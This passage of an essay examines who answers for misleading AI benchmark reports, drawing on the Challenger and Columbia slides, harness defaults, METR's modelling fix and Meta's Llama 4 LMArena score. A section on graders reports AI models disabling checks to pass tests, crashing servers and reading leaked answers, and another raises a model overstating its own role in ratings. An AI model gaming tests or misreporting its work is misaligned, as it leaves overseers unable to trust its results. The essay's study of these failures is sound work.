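The GPT-5 slides contained plain errors, but presenters can also face criticism when everything on their charts is true. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets on an unusually cold morning.

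The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, sent NASA 13 charts and advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead. This followed years of decisions to keep flying even though the seals sometimes came back damaged.

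Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argues in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers were right about the danger but that their charts failed to show it. None of the 13 charts plotted seal damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, and the engineers left out flights with no damage. Tufte drew the chart he thought they should have made, which plots a damage score for each flight against temperature and shows that the forecast for the next morning was far colder than any previous launch. He also criticises the engineers for not putting their names on the charts, because readers can question an author only if they know who it is.

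The link between temperature and damage is easier to see when the flights without damage are included. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted signs of heat damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights were spread at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. Someone who looks only at the seven damaged flights sees damage at both low and high temperatures and can easily miss the link.

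Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch, replied to Tufte with Wade Robison and two other co-authors in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). The paper says that Tufte's chart measures the wrong thing. His damage score includes erosion of the seals, but the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, which is hot gas getting past a seal. They had seen blow-by on one flight at 53°F and another at 75°F, so a simple plot of blow-by against temperature would not have settled the argument. The paper also says that the engineers did not have the temperatures Tufte plotted, and that he mixed seal temperatures with air temperatures.

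Tufte is right that leaving out the undamaged flights weakened the case, and the commission's count supports him without relying on his damage score. But the reply is stronger on responsibility. A presenter can be at fault for leaving out evidence only if they had it or could have got it in time, and the engineers had only hours to prepare. Boisjoly knew better than Tufte what was available that evening, although he had his own conduct to defend. The engineers also recommended against launching, which was the conclusion that mattered, and the managers who rejected it could have asked for the missing flights themselves.

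### Reasonable checks and prompt correction

The cases support a limited duty. A presenter must make the checks that a sensible person would make with the same time, knowledge and access, and must promptly correct the result if it turns out to be wrong. She does not have to guarantee that the result is true. If she did, the product manager would have to answer for a summary script she has never seen, and the Thiokol engineers for temperature data they did not have.

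The duty is stricter when the error is visible on the slide. A presenter could see that the bar for 69.1% was no taller than the bar for 30.8% without logs, statistics or help from a colleague. For the deception slide, the presenter would have had to look up the correct figure, but the mismatch was enough reason to do so. A presenter who has no time to find out whether the bar or the number is wrong can leave the slide out. Being tired or rushed makes such a mistake easier to forgive in one person, but it is a weak excuse for a company that listed 18 presenters.

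Presenters also have more responsibility if they know more. The analyst, who presented the 85% figure to her colleagues, had no more checking to do and only needed to write a note.

A presenter, like the company, has a duty to correct an error once she learns of it. Altman met part of this duty by quickly admitting the error, but leaving the video up unchanged fell short of it, because someone who watches it later sees the wrong bars and may never read his posts. Fortune found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate and four other figures in the GPT-6 Astra launch post after announcing it, so people who had already read the post could also miss the changes.

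### The moral crumple zone

Even a limited duty could fall on the wrong person, because viewers see the presenter but, at a large company, mostly don't see the people who chose the test, wrote the scripts and set the deadline. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes a similar problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and the company behind it.

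One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that this neglected the role of automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

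The product manager could become a crumple zone in the same way. If the company dismisses her over the 85%, it can say it has dealt with the problem while it keeps using the script. Altman's explanation of the GPT-5 charts carried a milder version of this risk. He said "us" and blamed nobody by name, but he still traced the charts' errors to tired employees rather than to whoever planned a launch that needed them to work through the night.

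Elish's argument does not excuse every presenter. Pilots in an emergency have seconds or minutes to understand what a machine is doing, whereas the product manager has an hour, can phone someone with questions and can choose to say less. Some presenters are also senior. The person who showed the benchmark results at the GPT-5 launch led a research team, and someone in that position can probably insist on a change to a slide.

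The objection is much stronger against punishing the presenter than against asking her to explain herself. The board can reasonably question the product manager first, because she knows when the slides arrived, who sent them and what she asked. If she made the checks that an hour allowed, the board should then question the people who had more time and information. If she asked to drop the slide and her manager refused, he made the decision to show it.

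## The part played by report templates and evaluation software

In the invented case, the head of research could truthfully tell the board that the results table contributed to the error because it had no column for excluded tasks, and that the summary script contributed too. A faulty template or tool does not by itself mean that no employee has to answer for the result, though people who blame one often imply this. When a ladder breaks under a painter, it still makes sense to ask who bought it, who was supposed to inspect it and who knew about the loose rung.

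A template can be badly made for its purpose. One test is whether a competent, honest employee who fills it in as intended will probably leave readers with a false belief. The invented table is badly made by this test, because an analyst could have completed every cell correctly without mentioning the 40 tasks.

### Tables with missing columns

A missing column in a results table does the most harm when its contents would change how much readers trust the number beside it. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of tasks for measuring time horizons. With the old tasks, the upper limit of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate; with the new ones, it was 2.3 times. For an estimate of five hours, the upper limit would drop from 22 hours to 11.5. A table listing only the estimates would hide both this improvement and how wide the range still was.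 In a note that METR (2026) published the same month, one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Adding a column for sample size helps, but it can also mislead. The new set has 31 tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. A cell containing "31" would be accurate but wouldn't show that most of the times are estimates.

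A launch slide usually has room for one number per model, so someone has to choose which result to show. For the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, it could be the average score or the much higher share of tasks the agent solved at least once in five attempts, and the slide would have no room for the number of attempts.

A column for excluded tasks also makes it harder for an analyst to hide them. With such a column, the analyst in the invented case would have had to enter 40, leave the cell blank or enter a false zero. Without it, she could conceal the exclusions she knew about and still submit a complete table.

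### The slide about Columbia's foam damage

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers assessed the damage and briefed NASA using slides from Boeing, one of its contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) devoted a page of its report to one of those slides.

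The engineers had used a computer model called Crater to predict how far debris would penetrate the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so the engineers regarded it as conservative, meaning likely to overestimate damage, and titled the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". But the tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the piece that hit the shuttle at 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large. Later analysis put the ratio at 400. The tests therefore gave little reason to expect Crater to overestimate the damage from a piece that large.

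The two volumes appeared in the last line of the slide, but readers had to calculate the ratio themselves. Edward Tufte, whose analysis the Board printed beside the slide, counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences. He pointed out that "conservatism" in the title referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to fatal. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

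The Board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it dealt with a threat to life. It also criticised NASA's wider reliance on such slides, which officials repeatedly gave the Board during the investigation when it had expected technical reports.

The slide layout explains at most part of what went wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the damage briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, but was reduced to a three-minute item when it reached the team managing the mission. A manager gave that team a spoken summary that left out the uncertainties. The layout may have misled this manager and anyone else who opened the e-mailed slides, but it could not have misled people who only heard the summary.

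### Whether the format was to blame

In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, an online discussion of the slide, Tufte (2003) blamed PowerPoint itself, calling the program "inherently defective". He rejected the argument that its users are at fault, because that would mean that nearly all PowerPoint users are stupid and nearly all users of other methods are not. He cited as evidence several thousand slides, five case studies and comparisons with other ways of presenting information.

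Other contributors objected that the format was not to blame for the wording. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, argued that a vague pronoun would be just as vague in a Word document, and that reassurance based on 3-cubic-inch pieces would be bad logic in any program. David Glover, an advertising writer, drafted bullet points warning that the tests used small pieces, that a much larger one struck the shuttle, and that nobody knew how much damage it could do. His draft put the piece at only 10 to 20 times the size of those in the tests. This is far too low by volume, an error that a different layout would not have corrected.

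The slide supports the objectors on one point. Tufte's proposed title is shorter than the engineers', so they had room to put the warning at the top. His comparison of formats is also open to doubt. People tend to use slides for short meetings and written reports for detailed work, so slides would contain less analysis even if the program had no effect on anyone's thinking. When a reader asked for scientific evidence, Tufte offered the Board's experience as a fairly clean test, but it had no comparison group.

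Tufte is more persuasive when he criticises the use of slides in place of reports. In a technical report, the engineers would have had to explain in full sentences why results for 3 cubic inches applied to 1,920, and a reader could have checked the reasoning. NASA's managers chose to accept slides instead, despite an earlier warning. Tufte notes that Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the Challenger accident, complained in a 1988 book about the bullet points in NASA's briefings.

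Tufte eventually conceded that the presenter is ultimately responsible for a poor presentation, though he added that "it is more complicated than that". It is fair to ask the engineers about the title and the order of the lines, which they controlled. Whoever let slides replace reports should answer for that practice.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated the Crater program in much the same way. It called the program unsuited to the task, but directed its criticism at the people who used it and managed its use. The analyses had recently moved from a Boeing team in California to less experienced engineers in Houston. The Houston engineers used Crater far outside the range that tests had covered, and neither they nor the shuttle managers asked the California team for help. The managers had less excuse for not asking, because a risk assessment in October 2002 had predicted that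 the move would make flights riskier.

### Default settings and the choice of harness

Unlike the layout of a slide, the settings of evaluation software usually don't appear in the finished report. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. The default temperature is 0.0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. OpenAI published two of the four, one with a default of 0.5 and the other with 1.0. An engineer who runs one of these programs without specifying a temperature uses the default its author chose. The programs also word the instructions differently.

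Epoch AI then tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI says that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied by about as much when the settings stayed the same. The 6-point gap is about 12 of the 198 questions. If the two scores are independent, that is roughly 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the usual test requires.

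The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated the range of 74 to 80% and attributed it to the configuration, without the caveat. Its readers would probably think the settings caused the whole gap. A writer summarising a long post, not a template or program, left the caveat out.

The evidence is much stronger for tests in which the model uses tools. Evaluators can change GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, by changing the harness, which Epoch AI calls a scaffold. These differences are much larger than those Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

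Both scores may be correct. A standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, while a harness built for one model better shows what that model can do as a product, so the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company uses different harnesses for two rows of a chart, someone there either chose to do so or failed to notice.

The service that runs the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI tested open models through many services and, for this experiment, counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer. Some services refused requests because of traffic limits, and others cut answers short. According to The Decoder, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best services and below 40% through the worst. The low scores were partly due to faults in the services. In the scores it normally publishes, Epoch AI does not count these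 failed requests as wrong answers and tries to resolve the errors first.

When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through an intermediary, Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have wrongly reported that extra reasoning does not help the model.

### METR's modelling correction

Some errors enter after the test is over, when software turns the results into an estimate. METR calculates time horizons by fitting a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time each task takes a skilled person:

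p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The software searches for the values of h and β that best fit the results. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty of β², which made every curve slightly flatter than the results justified.

A flatter curve can lengthen a strong model's horizon, because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon and the curve has to extend beyond them. Suppose the results fix the curve at an 80% success rate on two-hour tasks. With a slope (β) of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 2 × 4, or 8 hours. With a slope of 0.9, it reaches 50% at 2 × 4^(1/0.9), or about 9.3 hours, which is 17% longer for the same performance.

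METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the penalty a mistake and reports that correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the old figures were up to 25% higher than the corrected ones. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less. METR has no model of its own to sell, so it is unlikely to have made the mistake to flatter a product.

Even so, the error was smaller than the uncertainty METR had already published. Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR also tried other reasonable ways of drawing the curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Readers could tell from the interval, but not from the headline figure alone, that the estimate could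 be off by more than this error.

METR also gave a proper account of the error, publishing the faulty formula, the value of the setting, the date of the fix and the effect on each model. It explained that the penalty is still in the code but makes no practical difference, because the results are now weighted so heavily. People outside METR can check all of this without knowing who first set the value.

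### Graders that accept a cheat

A grading program can give credit for something its author never meant to reward. Hamin and Edelman studied this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, and published their findings in November 2025. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's records of past evaluations and found two kinds of cheating: "solution contamination", in which the model gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it exploits a gap in the scoring.

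| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Minimum share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
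| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal benchmark) | Crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

How much cheating affects a score depends heavily on the benchmark. If 0.2% of the 400 attempts in the invented case had passed by cheating, the correct score of 76.5% would include about one false success. At 4.8%, it would include about 19, and excluding them would lower the score to about 72%. The rates in the table are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

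In its background to these findings, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, argues that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for the validity of a measurement. Even if a model had no idea that crashing the server was against the rules, the resulting score does not measure skill at exploiting the weakness, and an evaluator who publishes it as such a measure is accountable for that claim. This is also why METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating before it could report any figure.

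Graders also need maintenance, because a grader that was adequate for one generation of models may fail with the next, even if its code has not changed. NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

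According to The Decoder, a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench and attracted a lot of attention in its first few days. A developer then found that the test environment apparently contained the code's full history, including later fixes, and that the model had read the answers there. A NIST page from November 2025 describes the same loophole, so anyone who has run the benchmark since then could have known to check for it.

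### AI as the tool that makes the report

A company can also ask an AI model to write the summary script, draw the chart or rate the results. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, critics objected to a chart in the launch material. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested that Anthropic's staff had trusted Claude too much. This is a conjecture about how the chart was made, and the chart's flaws cannot confirm it, because people also make bad charts without AI.

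Staff answer for the chart whether they drew it themselves or accepted it from Claude, and whoever approved the launch material answers for publishing it in either case. Brundage's conjecture therefore matters less for accountability than for preventing the next error, since a team that relies too heavily on Claude needs a different remedy from a team that is short of time.

Anthropic also replaced a chart for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, because of the method used to produce it. Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes the original, which compared the cost and performance of models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and showed Sonnet 5 lagging behind Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company had used a simpler method than its standard one and underestimated the model. The new chart uses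 the same set-up as the system card.

Anthropic's explanation may well be correct, and the company told readers about the change. But a company has a commercial reason to look for a mistake in the method only when a chart is disappointing. The staff who approve charts should be able to show that they check flattering ones just as carefully.

Anthropic has also used AI to produce a headline figure about itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings behind this figure. A model might favour work by similar models, or treat a confidently worded record of a task as evidence that Claude had led it.

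The low figure for February suggests that the rater labelled little ordinary work as led by Claude that month. If the same rater used the same criteria in August, a constant error of that type could not explain the rise of 25 points. The error may have grown, however, for instance if Claude wrote more of the records by August and overstated its own part. People who know the work could check for this by rating a sample without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic's staff chose the rater and the criteria, so they are the people to ask how well the ratings agree with human judgement.

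Disclosing the use of AI, as Anthropic did, does not establish that anyone can defend the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation or claim that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. A peer reviewer who asks a model to polish the wording of her own criticisms still owns them, but a reviewer who submits a model's criticisms without being able to assess them does not. By the same standard, a designer who has Claude draw a chart can answer for it if he has compared every bar with the results table, but not if he has only glanced at the chart, even if he says openly that Claude drew it.

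Ye's position paper uses two illustrative cases, peer review and journalism, and contains no evidence about AI companies. The distinction is still useful because it identifies something a manager can find out by asking the designer to explain the chart.

### Why a template or a program cannot be accountable

A results table cannot give a forum the explanation that Bovens's definition requires. The board can read the summary script to learn how it handles unfinished tasks, but the board has to ask the engineer or find her notes to learn why it handles them that way.

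The board can find the script unfit for this benchmark, but it cannot blame the script, because it could not recognise a reason to act differently. The company also cannot punish the script, because a script has no interests to harm. Deleting it protects future reports but does not compensate the customer or deter errors by the next script, whereas dismissing or retraining an employee can change how her colleagues behave.

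Language models complicate the argument, because a model will usually produce an explanation when asked. That explanation may not describe what led to the chart, and the model has no job, money or reputation to lose if it is false. Retraining may improve the model's behaviour, but people decide whether to retrain it, and people have to tell the customer what went wrong. If the model were treated as the accountable party, the forum could not make anyone do either.

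People still blame computers. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this habit in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restate it as blaming computer systems as if they were moral actors. A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that an algorithm that caused an outcry among UK school students did exactly what people had told it to do. The public blamed the algorithm, while the people who specified it kept their positions.

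That reply works well for the summary script, which followed its rule perfectly, but less well for a chart drawn by a language model, because nobody specified the height of each bar. Responsibility for the chart rests on the decision to delegate it and on the checks that followed.

Bugs are another of Nissenbaum's barriers, because developers may avoid responsibility by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable. This is partly true, since large programs nearly always contain some errors, and it would be unfair to blame a careful engineer for each one. But she should still explain how she tested the program, how she learned of the error and what she did about it. METR did this for its penalty without claiming that the mistake was inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability,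 the duty to compensate for harm, and that Nissenbaum stresses answerability instead. On that view, an engineer can be answerable for a bug without owing compensation for it.

When a template or program contributes to a false report, the forum should question the people who controlled it. Whoever chose the default or decided to use it for this benchmark can explain why it seemed suitable. Whoever maintains the software can say when they last checked it against the benchmark's rules. Anyone who learned of the defect can say what they did next. In the invented case, these are different people. The board should ask more of whoever applied the script to this benchmark than of the engineer who wrote it for another. The analyst neither wrote nor maintained the script, but she should explain what she did once she knew about the 40 tasks.

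### When nobody chose the default

Many defaults have no clear author. An engineer may have copied a temperature of 0.5 from an example years ago, and a dozen people may each have changed a heading in a results table. If no one person chose a default, holding one person accountable for it seems arbitrary.

An engineer who runs evaluation software with its default settings can fairly be said to have chosen the settings that evaluators know to be important. Applying this to every setting would be too strict, because a harness can have hundreds and an engineer cannot investigate each of them before every run. After Epoch AI's measurements, an engineer who compares two models on SWE-bench Verified can hardly say that she had no reason to think about the harness.

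It is better to base accountability on maintenance, because this does not depend on who made the original choice. The owner of an old house did not design its wiring but still has to keep it safe. A company can likewise make someone responsible for maintaining the script and the results table, and that person can answer for their current state even if nobody remembers how they began. If no one has the job, the board can question the manager who could have assigned it.

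People can also become responsible for a fault they did not introduce once they know about it. If a colleague tells someone that the script drops unfinished tasks, that person has to correct the fault or report it to someone who can. It is no defence that the rule was there before they joined.

These answers will not always lead to a person who deserves blame. A dozen people may each have made a reasonable change, and the fault may come from a combination none of them could have foreseen. This is a version of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. The company still has to put someone in charge of the script. If a manager knows about the fault and leaves that job unfilled, that decision is an identifiable cause of the next false figure.

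## The responsibility of executives

The invented company's chief executive never saw the summary script or the log, and she did not know that 40 tasks were missing from the count. Many people would still expect her to answer for the 85%. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Executives set the launch date, decide how many people check results, and reward staff for good ones.
2. They gain from a strong figure.
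3. They could have found the flaw by asking.
4. So they answer for the figure even if they did not know it was wrong.

### Control, gain and the chance to ask

The first premise is the strongest. The chief executive chose the date that left the evaluation lead one afternoon to check thirty benchmarks. Anyone could have calculated beforehand that, at twenty minutes each, the checks would take ten hours.

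Junior staff also cannot control some conditions of a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath under an agreement with Epoch AI to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. An evaluation engineer could hardly have negotiated or changed those terms.

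A rival's launch puts pressure on executives to release a model, but not to publish a particular score, so the chief executive could have released the model on Tuesday and the coding result on Friday. Executives who reply that competitors set the date do have some support from Branford and Kraft, who argue that much of the harm from benchmarks comes from practices that each participant can defend, even without explicit wrongdoing.

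Executives gain from a strong evaluation figure, but that does not show that they caused an error in it. Engineers with shares in the company gain too, and executives can lose a good deal when the error comes out. The gain matters mainly because it gives an executive a reason not to examine a favourable figure, so her lack of curiosity needs more explanation than a neutral reader's would.

The third premise is true of only some flaws. The analyst knew about the 40 tasks, so a question passed down to her would probably have exposed them. No question would have exposed the penalty in METR's curve-fitting software before anyone at METR had noticed it. An employee can also lie to an executive who asks.

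The conclusion follows from the first premise alone if "answer for" means giving an account to the board, because the chief executive is the person who can explain the schedule and the staffing. If it means deserving blame for the false figure, the third premise must also be true.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's release of Llama 4 shows how hard it can be to establish these things from outside. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one.

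The score is an Elo rating, a system from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above its opponent should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. A 100-point lead means about 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick came second with 1417, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Meta achieved that score with an "experimental chat version", which its own materials described as "optimized for conversationality", rather than with the model it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, tuned to human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*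 (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

| Version of Maverick | Ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Standard | 2nd |
| Experimental | Adjusted for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released | Standard, on 12 April 2025 | 32nd |

The fall from 2nd to 32nd may have been less serious than it looks. The Decoder points out that the gaps between models were often small and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. The same caution applies to second place, which Meta's readers had taken as a sign of real quality.

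Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, which the site's operators tightened afterwards. The operators already let companies test many private versions of a model without publishing the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, counted 27 private Meta models in the month before the launch, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. The audit found no private models from academic laboratories.

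Meta disclosed in the same sentence as the score that it came from an experimental version. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. But Meta still misreported the result, by the definition used here, because it used the score to support a claim that its product, Maverick, offered the best performance for its cost. Even a reader who noticed the word "experimental" could not have known that the released model would rank thirty places lower.

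### What Al-Dahle denied and what LeCun said

A more serious rumour spread in the same week that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that evaluators use to measure a finished model, which would have let it memorise answers. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces the rumour to an anonymous post whose author claimed to have resigned over how Meta had developed the model.

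Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, responded on X that the claim that Meta had trained on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early problems in the services running the model. Some low scores did have innocent causes. For example, the testing company Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43 after starting to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

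Al-Dahle therefore denied only that Meta had trained on test sets. He did not deny that Meta had entered a customised model on LMArena, which the company had already acknowledged. His published reply also left open whether the team had picked different versions for different tests. ITPro's headline, *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, makes the denial sound much broader than it was.

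In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said in the interview that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Reporting each test score from whichever version of a model did best can show a combination of results that no single version achieved. Suppose one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 65 and 78. Their averages are 70 and 71.5. A chart that takes the better score on each test shows 80 and 78, an average of 79, which no customer can get from either version. A company can produce such a chart without training on the test questions, so Al-Dahle's denial and LeCun's statement can both be true.

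LeCun was a senior insider, but he did not lead the team, and by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, a plan Smith (2025) had reported in November. His statement may still be true, but he may have been repeating what colleagues told him, and he had little reason to protect the project's reputation.

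Branford and Kraft refer to the "admitted manipulation" of the Llama 4 results. That phrase is stronger than LeCun's quoted remarks support, because an admission normally comes from someone who took part. In those remarks, he did not identify who chose the versions or accuse any executive of ordering that choice.

He said that, as a result, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved, and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".

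### Ordering, rewarding, failing to ask and answering afterwards

Zuckerberg could have been involved in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. The most serious would be ordering the flawed reporting. If the chief executive in the invented example had told the analyst to leave out the 40 tasks, she would deserve at least as much blame as the analyst, because she would also have used her authority to make a subordinate mislead people. No public evidence shows that Zuckerberg or any other Meta executive gave such an order.

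An executive can also reward flawed reporting without wanting it. The invented chief executive might promise the research team a bonus if the model beats its rival, and offer nothing to anyone who finds a mistake in the table. The Verge, citing a report in The Information, wrote that managers at Meta had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 because it did not meet internal expectations. A team under that pressure has a strong motive to look for a test on which its model does well. High expectations are normal, though, and do not by themselves show that Meta rewarded misleading results.

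A more plausible criticism is that executives failed to ask questions. Meta put the phrase "experimental chat version" in the short summary at the top of its launch post. Any executive who read that summary before publication could have asked whether customers would get the same version. Outsiders do not know whether Zuckerberg read it or what he asked. His anger, if LeCun described it correctly, could equally have come from having known nothing beforehand or from embarrassment at the publicity.

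An executive is still responsible for answering for a flaw afterwards, even if she neither ordered nor rewarded it and asked sensible questions. Altman partly did this when he apologised for the GPT-5 charts. Meta's public response offered less. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version also performed well on LMArena. When someone asked why Meta had launched on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." Neither the spokesperson nor Zuckerberg explained why Meta had advertised a score from a model it was not releasing.

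### When not knowing is a fault

Suppose a chief executive meets the evaluation lead two days before a model launch. She has five minutes for the coding benchmark and asks only whether the model leads. He looks at the table and says yes, by 85 to 79. Neither has lied, and she approves the results chart believing it is right.

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed cases like this in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). One of her examples is a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he has not read the latest issue of his medical journal. He does what he thinks is best when he treats the baby, so if he is at fault, it is for failing to read the journal earlier.

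On this analysis, the chief executive's responsibility depends on what she asked at the meeting, not on the launch. She had good reason to ask more. A six-point advantage over the strongest rival would be a major commercial claim, and she knew how little time the evaluation lead had for checking because she had set the schedule. She could have asked how many tasks the team had left out and whether the model would still rank first if they were counted. The evaluation lead would have had to ask the analyst, who knew both answers.

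Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, sets a much higher bar for blame. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. If it never occurred to the chief executive that her question was inadequate, she is blameless on his view.

The chief executive accepted a job that includes thinking about what might be wrong with a major public claim, so she is at fault if she fails to do it. A brake inspector who never thinks of looking at the brakes has likewise failed at his job, however sincere he is. Rosen's argument protects people from blame for failing to think of something, because nobody does that on purpose, but it also means that executives are safer from blame the less attention they pay to possible errors. The chief executive's fault is still smaller than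 that of someone who deliberately avoids finding out, and the board can question her whether or not Rosen is right.

The executive is much more at fault if the lead starts to mention a problem with the count and she tells him to spare her the details. She then has reason to suspect an error and chooses not to learn about it, so she deserves nearly as much blame as if she had known. If she instead asks about excluded tasks and he tells her, without checking, that there are none, most of the fault is his.

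Asking only whether the model leads also distorts the results over time. Suppose mistakes have raised two of the thirty benchmark scores by 6 points each and lowered two others by 6 points each. The average of all thirty is still correct. The chief executive asks why the model trails on some tests, so her staff recheck those and correct the two scores that are too low. Nobody rechecks the tests on which it leads, so the two inflated scores stay. The average is now 0.4 points too high, even though every correction was honest.

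The duty to make reasonable checks is more demanding for the chief executive than for the product manager with an hour to spare. The chief executive may know less about scoring rules, but she had weeks to prepare and could require any employee to answer her questions.

### Punishing a whole unit

The sidelining of the GenAI organisation that LeCun described is hard to match to any single event. In May 2025, about seven weeks after the launch, Meta divided its AI staff between a products team and an AGI Foundations unit. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that the second unit was responsible for the Llama models and would be led jointly by Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. Meta presented the split as a way to speed up development, and The Decoder's *Meta is splitting its AI department into AI Products and AGI Foundations* adds that the company planned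 no layoffs.

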